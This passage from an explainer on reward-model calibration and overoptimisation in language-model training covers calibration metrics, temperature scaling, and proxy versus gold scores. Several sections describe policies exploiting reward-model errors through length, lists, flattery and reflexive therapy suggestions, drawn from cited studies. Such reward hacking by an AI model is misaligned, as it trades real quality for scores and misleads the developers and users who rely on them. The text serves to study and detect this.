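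The tester has to subtract the lower score from the higher one. Preference datasets mark one answer in each pair as chosen, and if the tester always subtracted the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's, the first answer would win 100% of the time in every group. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for measuring reward models' uncertainty, avoids this problem by counting every pair twice, once with each answer first.

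The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the curve into one number:

ECE = sum over groups of (group's share of all pairs) × |predicted rate − observed rate|

An invented test with 1,000 pairs might look like this:

| Typical gap | Pairs | Predicted rate | Observed rate | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500 | 62% | 58% | 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02 |
| 1.5 | 300 | 82% | 72% | 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.03 |
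| 3.0 | 200 | 95% | 80% | 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.08, so the predictions are off by 8 percentage points on average. But the error is 4 points for small gaps and 15 for large ones. If a policy scores far above its starting point, the developer will mostly be reading large gaps, and the ECE will understate the error, so the whole calibration curve is worth reporting.

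Small groups make the curve unreliable. An observed rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 6 points with 200 pairs and about 18 points with 20. Because the ECE adds up absolute differences, errors in opposite directions don't cancel. In groups of 20 pairs with a true rate of 80%, even a perfectly calibrated reward model would show an average gap of about 7 points between predicted and observed rates.

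Pooling different types of prompts can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose a reward model predicts that people will agree with it on 70% of coding pairs and 70% of legal pairs, but they agree on 80% of the coding pairs and 60% of the legal ones. If the two sets are the same size, the pooled rate is 70%, and the model looks perfectly calibrated. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same problem with rain forecasts that are too high in one season and too low in another. Testers with enough labels can check for this by drawing a separate calibration curve for each type of prompt.

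A reward model can also have a perfect ECE and still be useless. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025), a paper on reward models that grade steps of reasoning, points out that a model which always predicts the average success rate has an ECE of zero. Similarly, a reward model that gave every answer the same score would predict 50% for every preference pair. If each pair were counted in both directions, the observed rate would be exactly 50%, so its ECE would also be zero.

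The Brier score exposes such a model. It is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, so lower is better. Always predicting 50% gives 0.25, while the reward model in the table gets 0.223. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a handbook on fast decision models, splits the score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error + uncertainty − refinement

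The calibration error is the average squared difference between predicted and observed rates. The uncertainty is 0.25 for pairs counted in both directions, and the refinement is the average squared distance of the observed rates from 50%. For the table, the Brier score is 0.0083 + 0.25 − 0.0357 = 0.2226. Perfect calibration would lower it by only 0.0083. Any further improvement would require a reward model that separates good answers from bad ones more sharply.

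### Why good ranking doesn't guarantee good calibration

In the table, the reward model's pairwise accuracy is 67%. If the developer tripled every score, the accuracy would stay at 67%, but the predicted rates would rise to 82%, 99% and almost 100%, and the ECE would triple to 0.24. This is because accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, while calibration also depends on the size of the gap.

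In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in reward models for programming. Their models read the record of an attempt to fix a bug and estimate the probability that it succeeded. Two early versions were almost equally good at picking the best of many attempts, raising the share of bugs fixed by 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. But one had about three times the calibration error of the other, and reinforcement learning collapsed when that version supplied the reward. Poor calibration may not have been the only cause, because that version was also worse overall at telling successful attempts from failed ones.

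In a later, cleaner comparison, they trained one model on two successful attempts for every failure and another on one success for every eight failures. When each model picked from 32 attempts by the same programming agent, 71.0% and 70.6% of the chosen attempts succeeded, respectively, but the ECEs were 0.121 and 0.541. The second model's ECE was likely higher because only 11% of the attempts in its training data were successful, while the agent succeeded about 67% of the time. The model probably learned to give low probabilities to everything, which does little harm to a ranking.

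A shift that adds the same amount to every score cancels in the gap between two scores, but it still changes the score of a single answer. Developers who read a single score as a probability therefore have to check its zero point as well as its scale.

### Familiar answers and high scores

Bai and colleagues plotted reliability curves for their reward models on held-out pairs from their own data. Models trained only on helpfulness comparisons were very well calibrated. Models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident, so crowdworkers agreed with them somewhat more often than the score gaps predicted.

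Bai and colleagues conclude that if a policy reliably reaches a given score, people will prefer it to a reference model at a predictable rate. They say this holds only if the people resemble the crowdworkers and the scores lie within the range tested. Reinforcement learning is meant to raise scores, so it can push them beyond that range. They also report serious failures at much higher scores.

They also found that, among pairs in which both answers scored above a threshold, accuracy fell as they raised the threshold. They offer three explanations. Telling two sophisticated answers apart may be harder. Excellent answers are rare in the training data, so the reward model has had fewer examples from which to learn what distinguishes them. Two high-scoring answers also tend to have similar scores, and human choices are harder to predict when the gap is small.

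A perfectly calibrated reward model would predict the human choice correctly in about 88% of pairs with a score gap of 2 and 62% of pairs with a gap of 0.5, so any selection that favours small gaps lowers accuracy. *WildReward* (2026), which trains reward models on users' conversations with chatbots, reports that predictions become more accurate when pairs with small gaps are left out.

Bai and colleagues later write that their reward models become less calibrated at higher scores, but the fall in accuracy doesn't establish this. A better test would compare pairs with the same score gap at different score levels. If the model is equally well calibrated at both levels, people will prefer the higher-scored answer about 73% of the time when the gap is 1, whether the answers are mediocre or excellent. If that figure drops to 60% for excellent answers, the model is less calibrated at high scores,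 and the other two explanations become more plausible.

### Unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar answers

During training, a policy usually keeps answering the same kinds of prompts while its answers change, so it matters whether unfamiliar prompts or unfamiliar answers harm a reward model's performance more. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested the two separately in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. They took a public reward model and the English summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had collected, which resembled the model's training data. They then machine-translated the prompts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German, and averaged the results over the three languages.

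| Prompts | Answers | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 0.145 |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 0.108 |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 0.200 |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 0.198 |

Translating the prompts lowered accuracy by 2 points but improved calibration. Translating the answers lowered accuracy by 6.6 points and raised the ECE by 0.055. Some of that accuracy loss may be due to the labels, because people had compared the English originals, and machine translation can blur the differences between two summaries. The experiment also covers only one reward model and one dataset.

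LeVine and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced random words to vary how unfamiliar the text was. When they changed a few words in the answers, accuracy fell faster than the model's confidence, so the model became overconfident. When they changed many, confidence fell too, and calibration ended up better than on the original text. However, predictions close to 50% are well calibrated on gibberish but useless, and LeVine and colleagues warn that the original labels may no longer apply to such text. The translated answers behaved like text with about 15% of its words changed, which falls in the overconfident range. A policy's answers during training probably fall there too, since they are fluent and differ only moderately from those the reward model was trained on.

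They also tried to detect unfamiliar pairs from the scores alone, using the quantity

−log(exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

This measure is high when both answers score low. It was higher for a pair of translated answers than for an ordinary pair 73% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The method has an obvious weakness for monitoring a policy because reinforcement learning raises the scores, so even very strange answers will look familiar if they score well. It also depends on each prompt's arbitrary zero point.

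### Calibration of current reward models

Thies and colleagues measured calibration on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that gives four answers to each prompt, one of them correct. They evaluated the Bradley–Terry reward models on its public leaderboard, leaving out a category of prompts with several correct answers. For each prompt, the four scores give a probability that answer i is the best:

P(i is best) = exp(r_i) / (exp(r_1) + exp(r_2) + exp(r_3) + exp(r_4))

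With only two answers, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. Their appendix prints r, presumably as shorthand for exp(r), which is needed because raw scores can be negative. They pooled the predictions for all answers, sorted them into ten groups by probability and calculated the expected calibration error (ECE).

Better-calibrated reward models also tended to be more accurate. The link was strong but imperfect, so a model's leaderboard rank isn't enough to tell how well calibrated it is. The link was strongest for safety prompts and prompts that test whether an answer stays on topic, and weakest for mathematics and instructions with precise constraints. Thies and colleagues suggest that quality in the first two categories is a matter of degree, so a model's confidence can vary with it, whereas a small error in a calculation makes the whole answer wrong.

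RewardBench 2 has a fixed correct answer for each prompt, so it tests something different from agreement with human choices. Suppose people prefer the correct answer to a wrong one 73% of the time, and a reward model predicts 73%. The benchmark counts the correct answer as the winner every time, which makes the model look underconfident.

*RewardUQ* used the earlier RewardBench benchmark to test reward models built on two language models, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. All had an ECE below 0.1. The smaller models mostly predicted rates near 50%, and were slightly overconfident when their predictions were further from 50%. The team had chosen settings that kept the ECE under 0.05 on validation data, so these results are for well-tuned models.

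Treating a single score as a probability can produce much larger errors. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) applied the sigmoid function to the raw scores of Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model trained on 26 million preference pairs. On a benchmark where 47% of the answers were correct, this method predicted that 90% would be. Such a mismatch is unsurprising because the scores have an arbitrary zero point.

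### Calibration while the policy changes

All these tests used fixed sets of answers. Agnihotri and Kapoor also measured calibration during a training run, and their results suggest that it doesn't have to worsen as the policy changes. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on maths problems for 100 steps, with 256 answers per step and 25,600 in all. The reward came from a judge model with about 26 billion parameters that estimated the probability that each final answer was correct. Before training, they corrected these probabilities using 1,024 labelled answers from four other language models, and they kept the correction fixed during training. They checked which answers were correct using an answer key that wasn't part of the reward.

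For comparison, they ran the same training with a softmax judge. This was the language model they had built the first judge from, with the same prompt and correction method, but they read its probabilities from its next-word predictions instead of from a layer trained to make decisions.

| | Decision judge | Softmax judge |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.074 | 0.141 |
| Brier score | 0.077 | 0.106 |
| Average reward minus share of correct answers | −0.04 to −0.06 | −0.09 to −0.13 |

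The decision judge scored the policy's answers slightly too low, by about the same amount throughout the run. If the policy had been learning to exploit the judge's errors, the average reward should have risen relative to the share of correct answers. The average error could also stay steady if individual errors cancelled out, for example if some wrong answers scored higher over time while some correct ones scored lower. The low ECE and Brier score make much cancellation unlikely over the run as a whole, but a change confined to the last few steps would barely affect either metric.

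Much of this may not carry over to reward models trained on human preferences. The correctness of a maths answer doesn't depend on who labels it, or change as the policy improves. The judge was also about fifteen times the size of the policy, so it could probably solve most of the problems itself. People who compare two essays or two pieces of advice have no answer key, and a policy can gain their approval through qualities such as length or confidence.

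One hundred steps is also a short run. The policy's accuracy on a held-out maths test rose only from 72.2% to 76.8%, so most of its answers were probably the same kind at the end as at the start. Agnihotri and Kapoor ran each experiment once, with one policy. Their result is good evidence that calibration can persist through a modest change in the policy, but it doesn't show what happens over thousands of steps, or when the policy is trained to please people.

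Their follow-up shows that calibration can easily fail. They trained the policy for 50 steps on only the 1,758 problems it had mostly failed before training, with the same judge and correction. The judge was now overconfident. It gave an average probability of 0.28 that an answer was correct, but only 17% were, and the ECE was 0.11. It still separated correct answers from wrong ones well, giving the correct answer the higher probability 89% of the time when compared with a wrong one.

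### Temperature scaling

If a reward model ranks answers well but its gaps are too wide or too narrow, developers can correct the predictions without retraining it. The simplest method is temperature scaling, which divides every gap by one positive number T:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)/T))

They choose the T that minimizes Bradley–Terry loss on held-out pairs. A value above 1 means the reward model was overconfident, and a value below 1 means it was underconfident.

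For the three groups in the invented test, the best T is about 1.9. The predicted rates become 57%, 69% and 83%, compared with observed rates of 58%, 72% and 80%, and the ECE falls from 0.08 to about 0.02. Rescaling does not change the order of the answers, so the accuracy is still 67%. *Safety-Flag* (2026) found the same pattern in language models that moderate content. The best temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0 and cut the ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing the ranking or the error rates.

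Temperature scaling corrects only for changes in scale. Developers can measure these changes directly by refitting the temperature, T, at each checkpoint. If T rises from 1 to 3 during training, a score gap of 1 that used to predict a 73% win rate now predicts 58%.

One temperature can't correct every part of a curve. In the example, the smallest gaps need a T of about 1.5 and the largest about 2.2, so the fitted value is a compromise. Isotonic regression is more flexible. It fits a step function from gaps to win rates that never falls, but it needs more labels to avoid fitting noise. Platt scaling multiplies the score by one fitted number, a, and adds another, b. *WildReward* fits a and b to score gaps, but b should be zero when comparing two answers. Otherwise the predicted win rate for tied scores would not be 50%, and the predicted win rates of A over B and B over A would not add up to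 100%.

The labels used to fit T should preserve disagreement. If five people judge a pair and split three to two, recording only the majority choice turns a 60% preference into a certainty, and the fitted T will be too low. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) compared temperatures fitted to single labels with temperatures fitted to the full spread of human judgements. Those fitted to the full spread were higher in all nine set-ups, by a factor of 1.3 in image recognition and 2.2 to 3.5 in language tasks. Some of the difference in the language tasks may arise because the examples with the full spread of judgements were especially ambiguous. The models were classifiers rather than reward models, but keeping every person's vote as a separate label is the remedy for both.

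### When an old correction meets new answers

A fitted temperature describes how the reward model behaved on one set of answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* warns that a correction fitted on earlier checkpoints stops being valid as the policy improves, but doesn't test this. The best evidence comes from related settings. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) found that temperature scaling removed only part of a preference-tuned language model's overconfidence in its answers to unfamiliar questions.

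Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted Platt scaling to maths answers and applied it unchanged to four other domains. It lowered the ECE of their decision judge in all four domains but raised that of their softmax judge in all four, including from 0.199 to 0.300 on instruction following. Whether a correction works in a new domain evidently depends on the scorer as well as the answers.

The failure on hard problems has a simple likely explanation. In the data used for the fit, 36% of the answers were correct, compared with 17% in the hard run. If the judge's outputs for correct and incorrect answers otherwise looked the same, that fall alone would require lowering b by

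ln(0.36/0.64) − ln(0.17/0.83) ≈ 1.0

The fitted value was −0.56, so it should have been about −1.57. This problem doesn't affect score gaps within a pair, because each pair always has one winner and one loser. A change in how well the reward model can tell answers apart can still affect them.

Suppose that after more training, people agree with the reward model on only 55% of pairs with a gap of 3. The old temperature of 1.9 still predicts 83%. Refitting the temperature on new labels can lower that prediction, but matching 55% would take a temperature of about 15, which would also push the predictions for smaller gaps close to 50%, even if they had been accurate. If people now prefer the lower-scoring answer most of the time, no positive temperature can make the predictions match their choices.

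Rechecking doesn't need a large dataset. For computer code, where the old maths correction worked worst for Agnihotri and Kapoor's decision judge, refitting on 100 labelled answers cut the ECE from 0.142 to 0.090. The source of the labels matters more than their number. They should cover the current policy's answers, including the highest-scoring ones. If the scores will be used to compare two checkpoints, each labelled pair should contain one answer from each checkpoint, because a reward model may favour one system's style.

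## Reading a rising score during training

Calibration tests use existing answers, but a policy in training keeps writing new ones, and the training algorithm favours those with high scores. An answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and training reinforces it either way. Over a long run, overrated answers can take up a growing share of the policy's output, until quality falls while the average score rises. Researchers often cite Goodhart's law to describe this problem, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

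### Proxy scores and gold scores

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quality changes as training pushes a score up. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. Its score, the gold score, stands in for true quality. This model picked the better answer in 100,000 pairs, and the researchers then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those choices. A smaller model's score is the proxy score, which training pushes up. Overoptimisation is training past the point where the proxy score still rises but the gold score falls.

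The team raised the proxy score with best-of-n sampling and with reinforcement learning, in the latter case mostly without a KL penalty. In best-of-n sampling, an unchanged policy generates n answers to each prompt, and the team keeps only the one with the highest proxy score. Both methods move the distribution of answers away from the starting policy's. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 for 1,000 answers.

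Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence. Bai and colleagues explain why the square root is a natural choice. While changes to the policy are small, its average score rises in proportion to the change, but the KL divergence rises with the square of the change. If R is the gold score, with the starting policy's average as zero, the formulas that fitted best were

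best-of-n: R = d(α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β × log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to each set-up, and this β is different from the penalty weight β used earlier. The α term raises the gold score, and the β term lowers it more the further the policy has moved. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and the formula also fitted later results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning fails close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite. In reinforcement learning, larger proxies had a smaller β and about the same α, so the gold score peaked later and higher.

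Overoptimisation also occurs in direct alignment algorithms, which train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning to results from these algorithms, using win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold score. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence.

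### A worked curve

In the formula for reinforcement learning, the slope of the gold score is α − β − β × log d. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.4, the slope reaches zero when log d = α/β − 1 = 1.5, so the gold score peaks at a d of about 4.5, or a KL divergence of about 20. The score falls back to zero when log d = α/β = 2.5, a KL divergence of about 148.

Gao and colleagues found no good formula for the proxy score, but late in training it grew roughly in proportion to d. The table assumes a proxy score of 1.2 × d throughout.

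| KL divergence | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 1.52 |
| 20 | 5.4 | 1.79 |
| 50 | 8.5 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 12.0 | 0.79 |
| 148 | 14.6 | 0.01 |

The checkpoints at KL 5 and KL 50 are almost equally good, although their proxy scores are 2.7 and 8.5. Around KL 1, each additional point of proxy score corresponds to a gain of half a point in gold score. At KL 20 it corresponds to no change, and at KL 100 to a loss of about a quarter of a point. In the terms used earlier, the scale changes first, because the same gap in proxy score corresponds to a smaller and smaller difference in quality. After the peak the order changes too, so the checkpoint with the higher proxy score is worse, and neither change is visible from the proxy scores alone.

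The position of the peak is very sensitive to β. Lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 20 to 106, so a safe limit from one project is a poor guide to the next. The limit also depends on the training method. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same proxy score. Policy size mattered less. With the same proxy, policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

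### How a rare error takes over

The simplest account of the gap between proxy and gold scores treats the proxy score as quality plus random error. Picking answers with high scores then selects for both. If quality and error are independent, follow normal distributions and have a mean of zero,

expected quality = score × (variance of quality) / (variance of quality + variance of error)

With equal variances, an answer that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2. This explains why quality lags behind the score, but not why quality falls, because under this formula a higher score always goes with higher expected quality. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may learn to score length rather than quality, and the policy will keep writing longer answers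 after length has stopped helping.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, analyse this selection exactly for a policy that perfectly maximises its average score minus a KL penalty. If λ is the weight of the penalty, that policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

starting probability × exp(proxy score / λ)

The proxy score is the gold score plus an error, so the exponential splits into exp(gold score / λ) × exp(error / λ). If the proxy overrates an answer by 1 point, the error multiplies the exponential by 2.7 when λ is 1 and by about 22,000 when λ is 0.1.

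A hypothetical policy shows how this produces overoptimisation. At the start, 49.5% of its answers are ordinary, 49.5% are good and 1% are flawed. The gold score is 0 for an ordinary answer, 1 for a good one and −2 for a flawed one. The proxy scores ordinary and good answers correctly but gives flawed answers a score of 2.

| | Start | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of flawed answers | 1% | 4% | 12% | 52% |
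| Average proxy score | 0.52 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 1.51 |
| Average gold score | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.55 | −0.57 |

This proxy would correctly rank 96% of the pairs that contain two different kinds of answer from the starting policy. But under a weak penalty, its one mistake makes up half of the policy's output. Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe the loss of quality as growing exponentially with the size of the error and with 1/λ. Strictly, the weight on each error grows exponentially, while the loss can't exceed the distance between the best and worst gold scores, which is 3 points here.

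### Two halves of the data

Developers who train on human preferences have no gold scorer. Asking people to compare saved policies is the rigorous check, but it is slow and expensive, so Bai and colleagues also used a cheaper one. They split their preference data in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained policies against one, the train reward model, and scored the policies' answers with the other, the test reward model.

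The train and test reward models agreed closely until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the train model gave a higher average score, and the gap widened. Bai and colleagues repeated this with policies and reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and found that larger reward models were more robust. They conclude that reward models become easier to exploit at high scores, which fits the loss of accuracy they saw in their calibration study.

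The check works because the policy has learned to exploit the train model's errors, and the test model doesn't share all of them. Suppose the train score has risen by 3 points, of which 1.5 come from better answers, 1 from errors that both models share, and 0.5 from errors that only the train model makes. The test score will have risen by about 2.5 points. The 0.5-point gap reflects only the errors that the models don't share, so a developer who took the test score as the truth would overstate the improvement by 1 point. Bai and colleagues warn that their experiments aren't conclusive because both models may fail on the same answers.

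The curves in any plot of two reward models need a common zero point. The natural choice here is to set each model's mean score on the starting policy's answers to zero.

### Errors that reward models share

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how much reward models' errors overlap. At each of three sizes, they trained five language models from scratch that differed only in their random seed. They then fine-tuned each one five times on the same preferences, producing 25 reward models per size. Reward models of the same size were almost equally accurate on data like their training data. For the middle size, accuracy on summaries averaged 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points.

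Optimisation revealed differences between the reward models that were not visible in their accuracy figures. When one reward model picked the best of many answers, models with different pretraining scored that answer much lower than models with the same pretraining did. Two reward models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best. Their rankings of a policy's answers also drifted further apart as training went on, especially with a weak KL penalty.

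In the check with two halves, both of Bai and colleagues' reward models started from language models with the same pretraining. Eisenstein and colleagues argue that the result may therefore understate how far the policy was exploiting the reward model's errors. A test reward model with different pretraining is a stricter check.

They also tried to prevent the problem by training against ensembles, which combined the scores of five reward models. To make combinations such as the median meaningful, they restrained the arbitrary constants in each model's scores by adding a small penalty on the sum of the two scores in each training pair. In best-of-n selection of summaries, a larger reward model scored the selected summary higher than the starting policy's 85.3% of the time when a single reward model made the selection, 87.3% with an ensemble that shared pretraining, and 90% with an ensemble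 whose models had different pretraining.

Even the more varied ensembles shared errors. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists, but after training against an ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length, as did the longest passage copied from the original post. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers. Every member of each ensemble gave these changes higher scores, so their agreement was not evidence of quality.

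Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that adding members to an ensemble doesn't remove the error they share. The effect of the members' independent errors shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n members, so the policy trained on the ensemble's average score approaches the one that training on the shared part of their scores would produce.

### How far a set of comparisons can take a policy

Gao and colleagues found that more preference data gave better gold scores, but no clean rule for how much better. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one. They assume that the quality of answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of m such answers is then about σ√(2 log m) above the average. A KL budget of K allows about as much selection as picking the best of e^K answers. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different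 answers, of which a share p is relevant to any given prompt. Whichever of these limits is tighter caps the improvement over the starting policy:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Leaving aside constants and p, the attainable gain grows very slowly, as the square root of min(log M, K). If every answer is relevant (p = 1), going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the cap by only 24%. With 3,000 comparisons, raising the KL budget above 8.7 doesn't increase the attainable gain, so Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the budget grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. Quality can't rise above the cap, but the bound doesn't imply that it must fall once the policy exceeds that budget.

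The experiment testing the rule used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. It recorded the highest gold score each proxy could reach on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 answers per prompt. A curve in √(log M) explained 95 to 99% of the variation. For the smallest proxy, a curve in log M fit almost as well (99.0%, compared with 99.2%), while one in √M explained only 80%. The experiment is strong evidence that the score grows slowly with M, but weaker evidence for the square root.

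Aouad and colleagues selected and reweighted answers from a fixed policy and did not train a policy. Reinforcement learning uses more KL divergence for the same gain, so a budget of 8.7 may be much too tight for it. For a training run, the rule is a better guide to how the budget should grow with new data than to how large it should be.

### One policy, two ratings

In 2026, many developers use judges, which are language models that compare two answers in text, while earlier projects used reward models that give numerical scores. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied overoptimisation with such judges in story writing. Their gold judge, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on votes on Reddit stories, labelled the pairs used to train smaller judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. During training, the policy wrote two stories for each prompt,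 a small judge picked one, and the algorithm made stories like that one more probable. The team saved stories every ten steps and had both the small judge and the gold judge compare stories from different steps, which gave each step an Elo rating from each judge.

In one run, a policy with 4 billion parameters trained against a judge of the same size. Between steps 320 and 460, its Elo rating under that judge rose from 1808 to 1972, while its rating under the gold judge fell from 803 to 502. The team fitted the two scales separately, so ratings can't be compared across them. The later policy would beat the earlier one 72% of the time on the training judge's scale, but only 15% of the time on the gold judge's. The gold rating was still 577 at step 450, so noise may explain the last part of the fall, but not most of it.

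Raychev and colleagues also compared judges that reason in writing before giving a verdict with judges that give only the verdict. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold labels more often at every size, but policies trained with the verdict-only judges reached higher peak gold ratings in seven of eight matched set-ups. In five of the eight, the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero. The written reasoning may not be the cause, because the team trained the two kinds of judge with different algorithms.

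A cleaner comparison used saved versions of one reasoning judge. The version with 79.2% accuracy on a fixed set of stories trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%. This accuracy evidently isn't enough to predict how well a judge will guide training, since the policy soon writes stories unlike those in the set.

### When the gold score is also a model's output

In all these experiments except Bai and colleagues' human comparisons, another model judged that quality fell, and its gold score might be wrong too. Gao and colleagues print one example, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Their gold model scored the right answer, a sponge, at 0.48 and an answer that describes a pothole as a structural weakness in a road at 0.55. Raychev and colleagues' gold judge agreed with the Reddit votes on only 79% of the human-written pairs, and nobody checked it on stories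 from late in training. In one set-up, when the policy's gold rating peaked, 94% of its stories had the same opening line.

Errors in the gold model can distort the result in either direction. If it shares the proxy's errors, it will also overrate the policy's answers, and quality will fall further than the gold score suggests. Eisenstein and colleagues found signs of this when evaluation with a language model that had no access to the preference data showed more overoptimisation than evaluation with a large reward model trained on the same data as the proxies. But if the policy moves to answers that the gold model can't score reliably, the gold score may fall even though people would see no decline in quality.

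Raychev and colleagues used a different, larger judge to compare stories from policies trained with the two kinds of judge. The policies trained with verdict-only judges won 42 of 80 comparisons, or 52.5%, with a 95% interval from 42% to 63%, which includes 50%. The study's ranking of the two kinds of judge could therefore be a quirk of the gold judge, which was itself a verdict-only model.

The evidence for overoptimisation itself is much stronger, because people have also observed it directly. Early in their project, Bai and colleagues had policies that recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. These policies' harmlessness scores were near the top of the range in the preference data. Later, crowdworkers' ratings improved across successive checkpoints but didn't match the reward model's predictions. Experiments with gold models show that a proxy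 score can diverge from an independent measure, and roughly what shape the curve takes. Developers can't use them to predict the score at which people will start to dislike the answers.

### Errors that do little harm

In the simplified model of training that Shang and colleagues analyse, some wrong scores do no harm and some even help. The reason lies in how hard training pushes each answer. When answers don't influence one another, that push is

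probability of the answer × (its score − the policy's average score)

An answer with a wrong score therefore gets little push if the policy rarely writes it. The formula also shows how a mediocre answer can slow the learning of a better one. Suppose a policy writes the best answer 0.1% of the time and a mediocre one 10% of the time, with scores of 1 and 0.8, and everything else scores −1. The mediocre answer gets 89 times as much push as the best one because the policy writes it more often. The policy may then write mostly the mediocre answer for a very long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, only the best answer becomes more likely.

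This differs from the earlier example, in which an error on 1% of answers came to dominate the output, because the policy there optimises harder. Shang and colleagues prove that errors on improbable answers stay harmless for a limited training time, but the maximum probability their proof allows for those answers shrinks exponentially as that time grows. An error that is harmless in a short run can therefore do serious damage if training continues.

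They used these ideas to improve the usual accuracy measure. Harm-aware accuracy does not penalize a misranked pair if the wrongly favoured answer still scores below the policy's average. They trained four language models against 13 reward models each, and harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the improvement in gold score better than ordinary accuracy did. But the correlation stayed below 0.4, and in some settings it was negative. Neither measure is reliable enough for developers to use without also monitoring the policy itself.

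### Signs to watch and when to stop

The proxy score alone can't show when it has stopped tracking what people value, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere. The best evidence is a human comparison between the current checkpoint and the best earlier one on the same prompts. With 400 comparisons, the margin of error on the win rate is about 5 percentage points. If the current checkpoint no longer wins more than half the comparisons while its proxy score is still climbing, the increase in score doesn't reflect an improvement that people value.

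Scores from other reward models can be checked more often than human comparisons can be collected. If the test score levels off while the train score rises, that is a reason to stop and collect human comparisons. A continued rise in the test score is weaker evidence of improvement, because errors the reward models share also raise it. If reward models with different pretraining start to agree less, that is another warning that the policy has reached answers on which the preference data gives little guidance.

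Surface features take very little effort to track. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists wordiness, flattery, excessive politeness and formatting tricks among the most common ways policies exploit a reward model. Developers can compare the policy's average length, share of lists, repeated openings and refusals with those of the preferred answers in the preference data. If the share of lists rises from 8% to 50%, that doesn't prove the answers are worse, but the reward model wasn't trained on people's choices among answers of that kind. Average scores near the top of the range in the preference data call for the same caution.

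Monteiro Paes and colleagues also propose a way to forecast overoptimisation before training. Developers sample answers from the starting policy and score them with both the proxy and a more trusted scorer. They then average the trusted scores, weighting each answer by exp(proxy score / λ). Repeating this for smaller values of λ traces the expected rise and fall of quality for an ideal policy. Real training algorithms fell well short of that ideal in the paper's experiments, and the sample can easily miss rare errors. In the invented example above, a sample of 100 answers has a 37% chance of containing no flawed ones, in which case the forecast would show no fall in quality.

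A stronger KL penalty is not a substitute for early stopping. Gao and colleagues found that strengthening the penalty affected the gold score in the same way as ending the run early and didn't improve the best quality reachable at a given KL divergence. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Too strong a penalty also limits quality. When Raychev and colleagues weakened theirs from 0.1 to 0.002, the peak gold rating in their data rose from 357 to 1122.

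The practical course is to save checkpoints throughout the run, let it continue somewhat past the suspected peak, and go back to the checkpoint that did best on a measure that training didn't use. That checkpoint needs a fresh set of comparisons, because the highest of many noisy results is partly luck. The stopping point doesn't have to be exact. On the worked curve, stopping at half the best KL divergence loses 5% of the possible gain in gold score, and stopping at double loses 7%. Stopping at a quarter loses 15%, and stopping at four times loses 38%, so the earlier checkpoint is safer when the evidence is unclear.

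## Retraining the reward model on the policy's newer answers

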